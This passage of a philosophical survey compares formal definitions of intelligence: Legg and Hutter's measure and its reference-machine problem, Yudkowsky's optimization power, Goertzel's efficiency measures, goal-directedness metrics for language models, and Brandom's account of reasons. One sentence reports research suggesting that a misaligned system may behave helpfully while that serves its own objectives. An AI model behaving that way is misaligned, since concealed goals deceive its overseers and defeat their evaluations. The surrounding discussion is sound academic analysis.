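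Alexander and colleagues suggest requiring symmetry between reward and punishment. In their setting rewards can be negative, and an agent that would behave the same if rewards and punishments were swapped seems to deserve a score of 0. They prove that a measure gives all such agents 0 exactly when turning any agent from a reward-seeker into a punishment-seeker flips the sign of its score. This makes symmetry seem reasonable to require, but it only determines how to divide weight between an environment and its mirror image, where rewards become punishments, and not how much weight the pair should get. Many conflicting rankings would therefore satisfy it.

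A more radical remedy is to stop using program length. Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, attributes the problem to treating intelligence as software, whose behaviour always depends on what interprets it. Bennett replaces simplicity, which depends on how a rule is written, with "weakness", which measures how many possible outcomes the rule allows. In Bennett's experiments, weak rules generalized at 1.1 to 5 times the rate of simple ones. Bennett also proves that no other criterion for choosing rules makes better use of examples, but the proof assumes a particular vocabulary for describing the world and treats every task in that vocabulary as equally likely. A different vocabulary would give a different set of equally likely tasks, so an arbitrary choice seems to remain.

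One can also change the agent. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp adds deliberate exploration to an agent like AIXI, and its average performance eventually approaches the best possible from its current situation, whatever machine it uses. Leike and Hutter are not sure this is a good standard. To meet it, BayesExp has to try actions it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet the standard by falling into a trap where no agent could do better. A guarantee about the distant future also doesn't determine which of two agents has the higher Υ.

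Sterkenburg argues that Solomonoff's theory supports all universal machines equally, so any argument that one machine is the natural choice has to come from outside the theory and would in effect favour particular assumptions about the world. That seems right, but choosing a machine can still be reasonable. Someone who wants to test warehouse robots, for example, has good reasons to pick a machine on which warehouses are simple. Those reasons come from the purpose of the test, so someone with another purpose could reasonably choose another machine.

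### A test on one machine

Legg and Veness had to choose a machine for the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), their sampled approximation of Υ. They noted that a machine resembling the programming language Lisp would favour environments built from lists, and one resembling Prolog would favour logical rules. A very complex machine could make each challenge about as common in the test as in the real world, but it would be hard to build. They chose a minimal language called BF, mainly because it is easy to generate valid programs in it at random.

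In each cycle, the BF program reads the agent's past actions and writes a reward between −100 and +100, followed by an observation. Legg and Veness discarded any program that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a cycle, which removed about a tenth of them. MC-AIXI scored highest in the longest trials. Its score rose steadily as it simulated more possible futures before each move, but taking more of its history into account seemed to stop helping beyond a certain point.

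To test how much the machine mattered, Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols from 5 to 2, 10 and 20, enlarged the observations, swapped the order of observation and reward, and allowed more computing time. The results stayed much the same, except that learning was slower when there was more to observe or more actions to choose from. This is modest evidence, since all of these machines are variants of BF. Legg and Veness find it somewhat reassuring that BF was the first and only machine they tried, so they had no chance to pick a favourable one, but they describe it as a single data point. Their results suggest that an ordinary choice of machine won't produce absurd rankings by accident, but don't show whether a Lisp-like machine would put two closely matched agents in the same order.

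Legg and Veness also expect AIXI to score highly on any machine if agents can practise on sample environments before the test. Practice would help an agent avoid a fatal first action, because it could discover the danger in training. Practice would help less with a dogmatic prior, because an agent that never experiments can practise for a long time without learning that the threat is empty.

Later theoretical work discusses the test's sign-flipping, which gives random behaviour a score of zero. Leike and Hutter mention a symmetric prior of this kind as a natural way to fix the random agent's score at the middle of the scale, and Alexander and colleagues study the same property in general.

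### Whether simple environments deserve more weight

People can disagree about which environments are simple, but there is also the question of why simplicity should count at all, which the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski raise in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. They find the word vague and point out that people interpret it very differently. They know of no serious reason to believe that simpler environments are more likely to be real. Simple and complex things coexist in nature, they say, where particles make up galaxies and cells make up mammals. They also ask why scientists should settle on one hypothesis when they could report what follows from each plausible one.

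Some of these objections don't apply to Legg and Hutter's measure. Kolmogorov complexity is precise once someone has chosen a reference machine, and Υ sums over every computable environment rather than selecting one hypothesis. The objection about likelihood is harder to answer. Legg and Hutter could reply that the weights only set how much each environment counts in the test, regardless of how likely it is to exist. But that reply would give up their defence of the weights, which appeals to Occam's razor as the rational way to choose among hypotheses.

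Dominitz and Manski also point out that a weighted average is only one way to judge decisions under uncertainty. Another is maximin, which means choosing the option with the best worst-case result. A third is minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best available result is smallest. In the two-environment example, the alternator falls short by 1 in the specialist's environment, while the specialist falls short by only 1/4 in the alternator's, so the specialist is the minimax-regret choice on any machine. Decision theory doesn't establish that any of these rules is more intelligent than the others.

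However, neither alternative can rank agents across all computable environments. Some environments never give any reward, so every agent's worst result is zero. Others give a reward of 1 for entering a long password correctly on the first attempt and nothing otherwise. For any agent there is a password it will almost certainly get wrong, so every agent's greatest shortfall is 1 or almost exactly 1. These rules can produce a ranking only if someone first narrows down the environments. Dominitz and Manski regard the ability to specify a realistic range of possibilities as central to intelligence, though they admit that "realistic" is vague too.

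### Negarestani's case against induction alone

Negarestani makes a broader attack in *Three Nightmares of the Inductive Mind*, a 2017 essay on the research platform Glass Bead. Its main target is inductivism, the view that induction, or inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, can by itself produce knowledge or a mind. Negarestani counts Hutter as an inductivist for equating general intelligence with compression, and Yudkowsky for a programme based on Bayesian probability. The essay tries to refute inductivism on its own terms and draws little on Negarestani's positive account of mind.

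David Hume's problem of induction is that it is logically possible for a past regularity to stop tomorrow, and arguing that regularities have generally continued so far uses induction to defend induction. Nelson Goodman added a problem that remains even if we agree to expect the future to resemble the past. Something is "grue" if it is either observed before 2050 and green, or not observed before 2050 and blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The same evidence therefore supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", which imply different colors for emeralds first examined from 2050 on.

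Goodman argued that whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on which words one starts with. If one starts with "green" and "blue", "green" seems simpler because the definition of "grue" mentions a date. But let "bleen" describe anything observed before 2050 and blue, or not observed by then and green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as grue if observed before 2050 and bleen otherwise, so for that person "green" needs a date. Goodman concluded that no formal feature separates the two hypotheses, and that we prefer "green" because we have used it in past predictions.

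For Υ, this is another form of the reference machine problem. Legg and Hutter continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 because the rule is simple, but on a machine with suitable built-in commands, the rule that gives 58 is simpler. Goodman's argument is therefore an objection to claiming that one ranking is correct, but not to giving a ranking relative to a named machine. The designer can also follow Goodman's solution and choose a machine whose basic commands match the concepts people have found useful. Negarestani would presumably reply that people would then be supplying the most important part of the intelligence. That is a good reply to someone who claims that a mind is nothing more than induction, but Υ measures an agent's performance regardless of where its concepts come from.

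Negarestani's next argument comes from Hilary Putnam, who wanted a universal learning method to be computable and to eventually detect every computable pattern. Putnam proved that no method can meet both requirements. Sterkenburg gives a short version of the proof. For any computable method that predicts binary digits, we can construct a sequence by calculating the method's forecast at each step and choosing a digit to which it gives a probability of 50% or less. If it gives 1 a probability of 70%, for example, the next digit is 0. The sequence is computable because the method is, but the method never learns to predict it.

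Solomonoff's predictor escapes Putnam's proof only because it is uncomputable. Its defenders reply that a computer can approximate it ever more closely, but Sterkenburg shows that this doesn't help much, because nobody can tell at any given moment how close the approximation is. Anyone who needs a forecast has to stop approximating at some point, and if a computable rule decides when, Putnam's proof applies to the resulting method. Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal prediction method, which supports Negarestani against anyone who hopes to build one.

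Putnam's proof has less effect on Υ, since Legg and Hutter already accept that AIXI is uncomputable. Leike and Hutter prove that on any machine a computable agent can still come as close as one likes to AIXI's score. The agent only needs a table of AIXI's moves for a long enough initial period, because later rewards count for so little, though nobody has a way to produce the table. Combining several kinds of reasoning, as Negarestani recommends, doesn't avoid Putnam's proof either. The proof applies to any computable method of prediction, even one that uses deduction or creative guesswork, and so to people if human thought is computable.

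The appeal to Kurt Gödel is the weakest part of the essay. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic contains sentences that it can neither prove nor disprove, and that such a system can't prove its own consistency. Negarestani infers that a purely inductive computational agent can never know which model it inhabits, so that any description of it is arbitrary. But Gödel's theorems are about systems of deductive proof, so adding deduction to a computational agent doesn't free it from their limits. The inference also seems to confuse two meanings of "model". An undecidable sentence is true in some mathematical structures that fit the system's axioms and false in others, but this leaves open what the agent can learn about its surroundings or its own program. An inductive agent can be confident of something without proving it. Negarestani limits the argument to purely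 inductive agents to avoid known objections to Putnam's broader use of Gödel, but this doesn't help if the theorems apply equally to computational agents that combine induction with other kinds of reasoning.

Negarestani's charge of circularity is more serious, because it concerns the justification for the simplicity weighting. Solomonoff, and later Paul Vitányi and Hutter, argued roughly that a preference for simplicity is reliable because a certain class of predictors, which favour data that short programs can produce, reliably arrive at the truth. Negarestani replies that one can describe the same predictors without mentioning simplicity, as those that spread their bets over all hypotheses of a computable kind. The argument then shows only that predictors which assume a computable source are reliable if the source is computable.

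Sterkenburg supports the main point. One can construct exactly the same class of predictors by choosing the weights directly, without referring to short programs. These predictors are reliable because they give some weight to every hypothesis in the class, and it isn't clear what Occam's razor adds. Negarestani's phrase "viciously circular" is still too strong for the theorem itself, which is a sound conditional statement. The reasoning is circular only when someone uses the theorem to show that the world favours simple hypotheses.

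Sterkenburg's mathematics also shows how much the weights matter in prediction. If forecasts are scored in bits, one that gives a 50% chance to what happens loses 1 bit, and one that gives it 25% loses 2. A predictor that starts by giving the true hypothesis a weight of 1/32 will lose at most 5 bits more in total than if it had known the truth from the start. With a weight of one in a million, the limit is about 20 bits. A poor choice of weights therefore adds a limited loss, after which the predictor does as well as if it had chosen better. But an agent with a dogmatic prior can keep doing worse forever because of its weights, so the reliability of Solomonoff's predictor doesn't show that Legg and Hutter's weights are harmless in a measure of how well agents act.

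## Intelligence as efficient optimization

Yudkowsky's definition starts with a score for a single result, based on the share of possible outcomes that rank at least as high in the system's preference ordering. To express this share in bits, *Measuring Optimization Power* takes its negative base-2 logarithm:

Optimization power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes)

Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes and a system brings about the fourth-best. Four outcomes, including the one achieved, are at least that good. They make up 4/1,024 of the total, or 2⁻⁸, so the system has exerted 8 bits of optimization power. Achieving the best outcome would have counted as 10 bits, the 512th-best as 1 bit and the worst as 0. Each additional bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved.

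Counting outcomes works only if they would all be equally likely without optimization. Otherwise the measure uses their probabilities. If the top four outcomes had a combined probability of one half without optimization, the fourth-best earns 1 bit instead of 8. Yudkowsky interprets the score as the surprise of an observer who assumes that no optimizer is at work, so a high score is evidence that there is one. But a commenter on the essay pointed out that if any optimizer that might be present would reach at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimizer, even though the chance of doing that well by luck is only 1 in 1,024.

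The score doesn't depend on how much is at stake. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a single switch determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, and someone who makes sure it is in the right position scores one bit. The score also doesn't reflect how hard the result was to find. A commenter named Toby compared two tasks that each require ten million binary digits as output. In the first, no two neighbouring digits may match. Only two strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, although a few lines of code could produce one. In the second, the digits must form an MP3 file of a nice-sounding song. Far more strings qualify, so success scores fewer bits, but the task seems much harder.

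Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because people immediately think of a short program that solves it. Someone who could only try strings at random would find it harder than the second. He thinks people are impressed by a more complicated quantity, which should be built out of optimization power. That seems a fair answer, but it means that bits measure how rare a result is, and the skill behind it needs a separate measure.

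### What the measure needs from outside

Υ requires an agent, an environment, a boundary between them and a channel that carries rewards. Optimization power requires none of these, so Yudkowsky can apply it to something with no clear edges and no inputs, such as a breeding population. But whoever measures optimization power has to specify an ordering and a measure over outcomes, whereas in Legg and Hutter's scheme the environments define the goals and the reference machine determines the weight of each environment.

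The measure over outcomes causes much the same trouble as the reference machine. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (mattmacdermott, 2023) calls it the default distribution, which gives the probabilities of the outcomes if the system doesn't act or takes some default action. One commenter on the post observed that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert. A default that reflects this must already contain the facts that make some goals easier than others. The commenter thought working out the right default was basically the whole problem.

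Scoring single results also rewards luck. Υ avoids this by using expected reward. If someone wins a lottery with one of ten million tickets, the result is worth about 23 bits. The 2023 post also defines the optimization power of an action as the expected number of bits from its outcome, which is almost zero for holding the ticket.

### From optimization power to intelligence

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimization. Besides optimizing, a system should succeed in many domains, and its score should take into account the resources it used. *What is AGI?* (2013), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, uses the same phrase to describe general intelligence.

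Three invented systems show how each requirement can change a ranking. The searcher tries about a million possibilities in any domain and keeps the best one. The specialist is skilled in the first domain but achieves nothing in the other two. The generalist does moderately well in all three.

| System | Bits in first domain | Steps used | Bits per 1,000 steps | Average over three domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
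| Searcher | 20 | 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Specialist | 15 | 1,000 | 15 | 5 |
| Generalist | 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |

The searcher ranks first on raw optimization power, the specialist on efficiency in the first domain, and the generalist on efficiency across all three. Legg and Hutter would not have moved from raw power to efficiency, because they leave efficiency out of the concept of intelligence. Yudkowsky includes it partly to keep natural selection, which had billions of years to work with, from looking as intelligent as human engineers.

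Dividing bits by operations is a crude way to measure efficiency. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, another of Yudkowsky's 2008 essays, gives the example of one mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations and another that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Their ratios are equal, but Yudkowsky suspects that the second mind is better designed. Comparing them with random guessing supports this. If each guess takes one operation, a random search needs about 2⁴⁰ guesses, or 1.1 trillion, to reach 40 bits, so the first mind hardly improves on chance. To reach 80 bits, a random search would need about 2⁸⁰ guesses, some 600 billion times as many operations as the second mind used.

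The requirement to work across domains excludes Deep Blue, which Yudkowsky compares to a bee that builds hives but can't build dams. Solutions from outside the stated problem also count under this requirement. Kasparov could have beaten Deep Blue by kicking the computer off the table, an action Deep Blue could not model or resist. The rules of chess forbid this, but *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* argues that such a shortcut is creative in real life, and that a definition shouldn't confine intelligence to a narrow problem.

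Yudkowsky doesn't require success in every conceivable universe, since most of them contain no order for any mind to exploit. On this view, humans are good at fairly simple processes in lawful universes. But neither essay gives a rule for which domains count or how to combine them. The table's equal weighting of three domains is arbitrary, and a different weighting could rank the specialist first again.

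### Hanson's objection about wealth and power

The economist Robin Hanson objected that wealth and power also help people achieve unlikely goals, so it wasn't clear how Yudkowsky's measure distinguished them from intelligence. Yudkowsky answered that he never meant bits of optimization in a single domain to equal intelligence, and his essay the next day divided optimization power by the resources used. On this view, optimization power measures a system's impact, and intelligence is how efficiently it uses its resources. If a billionaire achieves more than an equally intelligent poor person, the billionaire's money explains the difference.

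A historical example gives some support for separating the two. *Three Notions of "Power"* describes Benjamin Jesty, an English dairy farmer who knew that milkmaids sometimes caught cowpox and were then immune to smallpox. During an epidemic in 1774, Jesty infected his wife and children with cowpox to protect them. Louis XV of France, who had far more wealth and authority, died of smallpox that year.

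A reader raised a harder case, in which a village idiot learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. The idiot could then achieve far more than Einstein, just by knowing something Einstein didn't. Yudkowsky's answer works if the password counts as a resource. But Jesty's advantage over the king was also a piece of knowledge, and if that counts as a resource too, so does much of what people call intelligence. The definition needs to distinguish knowledge from the ability to acquire and use it, and dividing by resources doesn't do that.

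Hanson replied that the division made little sense and suggested using a production function, which gives a system's output on a task for each combination of inputs and features. Economists can then ask how much output rises when one input increases and the others stay fixed. Hanson thought the hard part would be grouping the many tasks and inputs sensibly and identifying which of them count as intelligence.

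In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky questions whether using a rate of increase is an improvement, since it also divides output by input, only in smaller amounts. Economists usually compare different inputs by their market prices, but this relies on hedge funds and other traders to do the valuing. Market prices also don't help measure the intelligence of a whole economy, because they are part of what is being judged. Informational goods are a further problem because two copies of a file are worth about as much as one.

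However, Yudkowsky concedes that dividing by total resources is "handwaving" and that there may be only a partial ordering of intelligences. One system would rank above another if it performed better with the same resources. This largely answers Hanson's original objection, because wealth can't explain a difference between equally wealthy systems. But it means giving up a single number, and it leaves two systems unranked if one does better with little computing power and the other does better with a lot.

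### Orderings that any object maximizes

If an observer can choose any ordering, every object gets a perfect score on at least one. A rock in a field, for example, scores perfectly on the ordering that ranks lying in exactly that spot above everything else. In a 2012 discussion, *How to measure optimisation power*, someone suggested scoring a system against all possible goals and keeping the highest score, but immediately saw the flaw, since everything would then count as having the goal of obeying the laws of physics and achieving it perfectly.

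Yudkowsky's remedy is to attribute a goal to a system only if doing so improves predictions by more than it adds to the complexity of the description. Suppose a coin lands in a random-looking pattern over 30 tosses. An observer could claim that the coin wanted this pattern, but stating that goal takes 30 bits, as many as stating the results directly, so the claim does not shorten the description. Likewise, "the rock wants to stay there" is no shorter than "the rock stays there".

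Spectators can't predict a strong chess player's moves, but they can predict that the player will usually win, and one short statement of the goal covers hundreds of games. Yudkowsky thinks it is useful to talk about goals when we can't predict a system's intermediate steps in detail but can still predict where it will end up. How useful this is depends on the observer, since a mind that could model human brains like moving parts in a machine might have no need to attribute goals to people.

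Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn a similar idea into a calculation. They describe a system either as a device, by specifying which outputs follow which inputs, or as an agent, by specifying a function that it optimizes. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each description from the system's behaviour alone. They illustrate the method with an object moving around a small grid. Like Yudkowsky, they make the result relative to an observer, since they treat the probability as subjective.

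*Discovering Agents* (2022) identifies two weaknesses in tests for agency based on compression. If a system makes only one yes-or-no decision, the description of its behaviour is already so short that mentioning a goal can't shorten it. A rock that happens to block a flow of water may also look like an agent, because such a test considers only what the rock actually does, and staying where it is happens to be the best way to stop the water. *Discovering Agents* instead proposes testing whether the system would act differently if its actions had different consequences. A person trying to stop the water would move if another position worked better, but the rock would stay where it was.

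This test excludes rocks without relying on how well an observer can predict them, but applying it requires knowing what would happen in situations that haven't arisen. A commenter on the 2023 post noted that the test also seems to count gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a neural network during training, as an agent. Another commenter, who wanted to distinguish optimization from agency, thought this strayed too far from the ordinary meaning of "agent". The objection matters little for Yudkowsky's purposes, because an optimizer doesn't have to be an agent in the ordinary sense.

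### Goertzel's version with explicit weights

Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, modified Legg and Hutter's measure to suit people and practical AI systems, which are partly general and partly specialized. Pragmatic general intelligence separates goals from environments and lets the user choose how much weight each receives. Efficient pragmatic general intelligence also accounts for resources. Goertzel's *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) gives the formula:

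Π_Eff(π) = Σ ν(μ) γ(g, μ) τ(|T|) [η(Q)/Q] V(π, μ, g, T)

The sum covers every combination of environment μ, goal g, period T and resource amount Q. V is agent π's expected reward for pursuing the goal during that period. ν is the weight given to the environment, and γ is the weight given to the goal within it. The factor τ is 1 if the period is a sensible length for judging the goal and 0 otherwise. η(Q) is the probability that the agent uses Q units of resources.

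An agent that earns 0.8 with four units of computing power contributes 0.2 to the sum, before weighting, while one that earns 0.5 with one unit contributes 0.5. But an agent that earns just 0.01 with a thousandth of a unit contributes 10, so an almost useless system can beat both of the others if it uses little enough computing power. Goertzel mentions an alternative that avoids this by treating low resource use as a separate objective alongside achieving goals. One system would then clearly beat another only if it did at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. This gives only a partial ordering, which Yudkowsky was prepared to accept.

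Goertzel measures breadth separately. He weights an agent's efficiency-adjusted scores in different contexts, rescales them to add up to 1 and calculates their entropy, which is higher when the weighted scores are more evenly spread. An agent whose weighted scores are equal in four contexts has a breadth of 2 bits, and one that succeeds in only one context has a breadth of 0. Because of the rescaling, breadth measures how versatile an agent is but not how capable, so an agent that does equally poorly in all four contexts also gets 2 bits.

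Choosing the weights remains a problem. Goertzel and Monroe, in *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence* (2017), admit that definitions of this kind always depend on who defines the measure of complexity. They suggest that much of intelligence may be finding the right language for modelling reality, and that optimizing within a given language is mere "mathematical crunching". They also discuss the view that intelligence is chiefly the ability to change oneself to understand the world in new ways, including adopting new goals. This is closer to Negarestani's view than to Yudkowsky's, though it doesn't require the system to justify its new goals to anyone.

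### Attempts to measure how much better an outcome is

Because Yudkowsky's score uses only an ordering, the second-best outcome gets the same score whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. The 2023 post tried to account for these gaps with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. But the scale and zero point of these numbers are arbitrary. Doubling all of them or adding 3 to each leaves the preferences unchanged, so neither should affect the score.

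The post's main attempt measures utility from the worst outcome upwards, which solves the problem of scale. It then calculates what share of the utility expected by default comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. However, adding a disaster with zero probability changes the scores of possible outcomes. John Wentworth's approach instead converts utilities into probabilities, so that maximizing utility amounts to minimizing description length. Under this approach, doubling the utilities doubles the number of bits.

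A follow-up post, *Optimisation Measures*, lists six formal conditions for a good measure. For example, an action should score zero if it leaves expected utility unchanged, and an action with higher expected utility should score higher. The post proves that any measure meeting all six conditions is expected utility with a particular choice of zero and scale. Such a measure adds little to the idea of utility, and one that adds more would have to violate at least one of the conditions.

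Yudkowsky's measure fails several of these conditions. Suppose the prizes are $0, $99 and $100, and by default there is a 1/2 chance of winning at least $99 and a 1/1,024 chance of winning $100. Getting $99 for certain is worth 1 bit. A coin toss between $100 and nothing is worth 5 bits on average, although its expected prize is only $50. This looks like a serious fault if the aim is to measure useful success. But a commenter on the follow-up doubted that the conditions were reasonable, and asked why robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it should take less optimization power than a menial job just because it brings in less money. The commenter was treating optimization power as a measure of difficulty, while the conditions are meant for a measure of benefit.

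The mathematician Scott Garrabrant proposed a measure that combines the two. It gives a system credit for the smallest disturbance to the default probabilities that would have produced an equally good expected result. Someone who reorganizes a whole town to gain ten dollars gets no credit for most of that disturbance. The measure meets five of the six conditions, but an action's score is no longer the average of the scores of its possible outcomes.

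*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) points out that a bare ordering also provides no way to add up how good a series of states is over time. One can judge the series by its worst or median state, but somebody has to supply that choice in addition to the ordering.

### Measuring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of how far a system is pursuing a goal at all. It is roughly how much better than chance one can predict the system's decisions by assuming that it is pursuing a given utility function. If the function is unknown, the method can consider a whole class of candidates. The measure develops Yudkowsky's idea that attributing a goal should improve predictions, and the paper gives algorithms for calculating it in formal models of decisions.

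*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates effort from ability, which optimization power combines. It compares a system's performance with what the system could have achieved by making full use of its abilities. A score of 0 means random performance and 1 means full use. If a system earns 50 points when random play would earn 20 and full use of its abilities would earn 60, its score is 0.75. In one task, a system that is bad at measuring blocks won't build the tallest possible tower, but it can still score 1 by doing as well as its measuring ability allows. The evaluator needs an accurate estimate of the system's abilities, and a score above 1 would show that the estimate was too low.

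Both measures infer something about goals from behaviour, and the same behaviour may fit more than one goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that this problem grows as systems become more capable, because a system with the wrong objectives may still behave helpfully when doing so serves those objectives. Looking inside the system may provide further evidence, but *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds problems with both behavioural and internal approaches and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting agents. Yudkowsky could accept much of this criticism because he already made the attribution of goals depend on what the observer can predict. The criticism is a more serious problem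 for anyone who hopes to identify a system's one true preference ordering.

*Defining AI Agents* describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that draws on American case law and philosophical writing about intent. One part assesses whether a system keeps a stable goal when its instructions are ambiguous or someone tries to divert it, and another assesses whether its reasoning is rational and consistent. Reasoning therefore affects the score directly as well as through its results. But a system may keep its goal because it resists manipulation or because it ignores a good objection, and an evaluator can't tell which without judging the objection.

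## Sapience as the ability to give and answer for reasons

An evaluator judging an objection has to know what someone has claimed, what follows from the claim and what would support it. Philosophers who follow Sellars think nobody can make a claim without some grasp of these things. They call this grasp sapience, the capacity to use concepts by giving and asking for reasons, and contrast it with merely sensing and responding.

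### Reliable responders and knowers

A thermostat responds to cold by switching on the heating. A patient trainer could teach a parrot to squawk "That's red" in response to red things, and the parrot might make fewer mistakes than a person. The squawks would be useful, since anyone who heard one could infer that something red was nearby. But on the view Sellars defended in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), the squawks wouldn't express knowledge.

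Sellars considered the proposal that "This is green" expresses knowledge if it comes from a reliable tendency to say so when looking at green things in standard conditions. The philosopher H. H. Price had dismissed a similar account of what words mean as the "thermometer view". Sellars agreed that a report needs the authority that comes from reliability. But he thought the person making the report must also recognise its authority, by knowing that such reports are a reliable sign of green things in standard conditions. This requires several concepts besides "green", including some idea of what standard conditions are. Someone who sees a parked car under an orange street lamp can say that it looks brown but that they would want to check in daylight. A trainer could teach the parrot to keep quiet under street lamps, but that would only make it a more reliable responder.

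Sellars concluded that when we call a state knowledge, we are "placing it in the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say. We are not giving an empirical description of the state.

This seems to lead to a regress. Jones can't know that a leaf is green without knowing that such reports are reliable. That knowledge has to come from earlier observations, which would have required the same knowledge, and so on. Sellars replied that Jones only has to know now that the earlier events took place. As a toddler, Jones said "green" in front of leaves without yet knowing anything in this demanding sense. Years later, Jones remembers such occasions and can cite them as evidence. The reply stops the regress, but it means that a small child's first correct reports don't express knowledge, and it isn't obvious when the child's later reports begin to.

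### Commitment, entitlement and incompatibility

Brandom explains in *Objectivity and the Normative Fine Structure of Rationality* that the parrot doesn't know that a red swatch is coloured, that it isn't green, or that one could back up the claim by taking a proper look. Because the parrot doesn't grasp what it would be committing itself to, it hasn't committed itself to anything, so it hasn't made an assertion even though it has made the same noise as a speaker.

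Brandom compares asserting to playing a counter in a game. A player's score consists of the sentences they have played or are prepared to play. Playing "The swatch is red" obliges the player to add "The swatch is coloured". Players sometimes fail to add what they should and still remain in the game. But the game must have rules of this kind, because a counter that never affected what else a player ought to accept would be idle. Brandom allows for the odd idle belief from which nothing follows, such as that cows look goofy, but he doesn't think all of someone's beliefs could be idle.

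A commitment is what a claim binds a speaker to, including the claim's consequences. An entitlement is the right to make the claim. Anyone who makes a claim accepts that others may, at least in some circumstances, ask what entitles them to it. The speaker answers by making another claim that supports the first. Asking for reasons would be pointless if people were automatically entitled to everything they said, so the score has to record both commitments and entitlements.

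Brandom calls two claims incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other, as with "The swatch is red" and "The swatch is green". This lets him define entailment without mentioning truth. "The swatch is vermilion" entails "The swatch is red" because everything incompatible with being red is also incompatible with being vermilion. The entailment doesn't run the other way, because being crimson is incompatible with being vermilion but not with being red.

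Other inferences are weaker. Someone entitled to say that a match is dry has a good reason to say that it will light when struck. But the same person may also be entitled to say that the match is extremely cold, which is a reason to think it won't light. Such a reason can be outweighed by another, and much ordinary argument is about finding out whether it has been.

### A conversation and its score

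Suppose Ana tells Ben at a party that the last train leaves at 11:40. Ben asks how she knows, and she cites the timetable in the hall. Ben points out that the timetable expired in May, and Ana looks and agrees. She can then either find better evidence or take the claim back. The table shows how Ben would keep her score.

| Move | What Ana is committed to | What she is entitled to |
|---|---|---|
| Ana says the last train leaves at 11:40 | The last train leaves at 11:40, so there is a train after 11 | Not yet examined |
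| Ben asks how she knows | No change | In question until she gives a reason |
| Ana cites the timetable in the hall | Also that this timetable gives 11:40 | All of it, as far as Ben can tell |
| Ben points out that the timetable has expired, and Ana agrees | Also that the timetable is out of date | Only the claims about the timetable |
| *If she defends the claim:* Ana finds the current timetable, which also gives 11:40 | Also that the current timetable gives 11:40 | All of it |
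| *If she withdraws the claim:* Ana takes it back | Only the claims about the old timetable | Both of those claims |

Ben's question doesn't change what Ana is committed to. The discovery that the timetable has expired doesn't show that she was wrong, since the train may still leave at 11:40, but she isn't entitled to say it will until she finds another reason. If she withdraws the claim, she gives up its consequences too. If she had told Ben that they needn't leave before eleven, she should now tell him that she doesn't know. She could also insist on 11:40 without offering any reason. She would then be committed to something she wasn't entitled to, and Ben would probably stop relying on her about trains, but she would still be taking part in the practice of giving and asking for reasons.

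Ben's score has no official status. Another guest, who noticed the expiry date on the way in, would have denied Ana's entitlement as soon as she cited the timetable. Each speaker acknowledges their own commitments and keeps score for everyone else, and they argue partly because their scores differ.

The conversation would be harder to score if the current timetable gave 10:50 and Ana accepted this but still insisted on 11:40. Her two commitments are incompatible, so if commitment to one always rules out entitlement to the other, she is entitled to neither, even though she has just read 10:50 in the current timetable. *Making "Reasons" Explicit* (Laurier, 2009) argues that Brandom can't mean this. Laurier suggests that a commitment rules out a rival claim only if the speaker is entitled to that commitment. On that reading, Ana keeps her entitlement to 10:50 because she has no support for 11:40.

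Ana and Ben could follow all the rules, agree on 11:40 and still miss the train. Brandom needs to allow for this because he treats commitment and entitlement as social statuses that depend on speakers' attitudes, and the truth about trains doesn't depend on those attitudes. To do so, he compares "The swatch is red" with "I am now entitled to the claim that the swatch is red". "Rational beings never evolved" is incompatible with the second but not the first, since a swatch could be red in a world where nobody was entitled to anything. The two sentences therefore have different contents. Likewise, Ana's claim was about a train, not about what she and Ben were entitled to say.

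### Negarestani's definition of general intelligence

Brandom's theory is about what it takes to assert or believe anything. In *Intelligence and Spirit*, Negarestani uses it to work out what would make something a general intelligence. He develops a toy model to consider what a simple automaton with sensors would need to become intelligent. Negarestani and Mackay mention a sense of space and time and the ability to communicate with other automata. According to a forum review, *Reza Negarestani's Intelligence & Spirit*, the automaton is named Kanzi, and the book discusses the development of language through ludics, the logician Jean-Yves Girard's theory of logic as interaction.

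Negarestani accepts that algorithms now reproduce many abilities once thought uniquely human. But he argues that accumulating learning algorithms won't produce standards for assessing and revising what they do. Those standards depend on how the processes fit together. General intelligence therefore differs in kind from a collection of task abilities, and a system that succeeds at every task but can't give reasons gets no closer to it by learning more tasks.

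Mackay asked whether this made "mindedness" a magic ingredient added on top of the algorithms. Negarestani answered that the difference lies in how judgements are connected. Anyone who judges that something is blue is also judging that it is coloured and that it isn't red, and no single specialised algorithm could handle all such connections. He thinks that enough different statistical and computational processes could handle them by working together. His definition therefore doesn't rule out machines, and it leaves engineers free to find their own way of meeting it.

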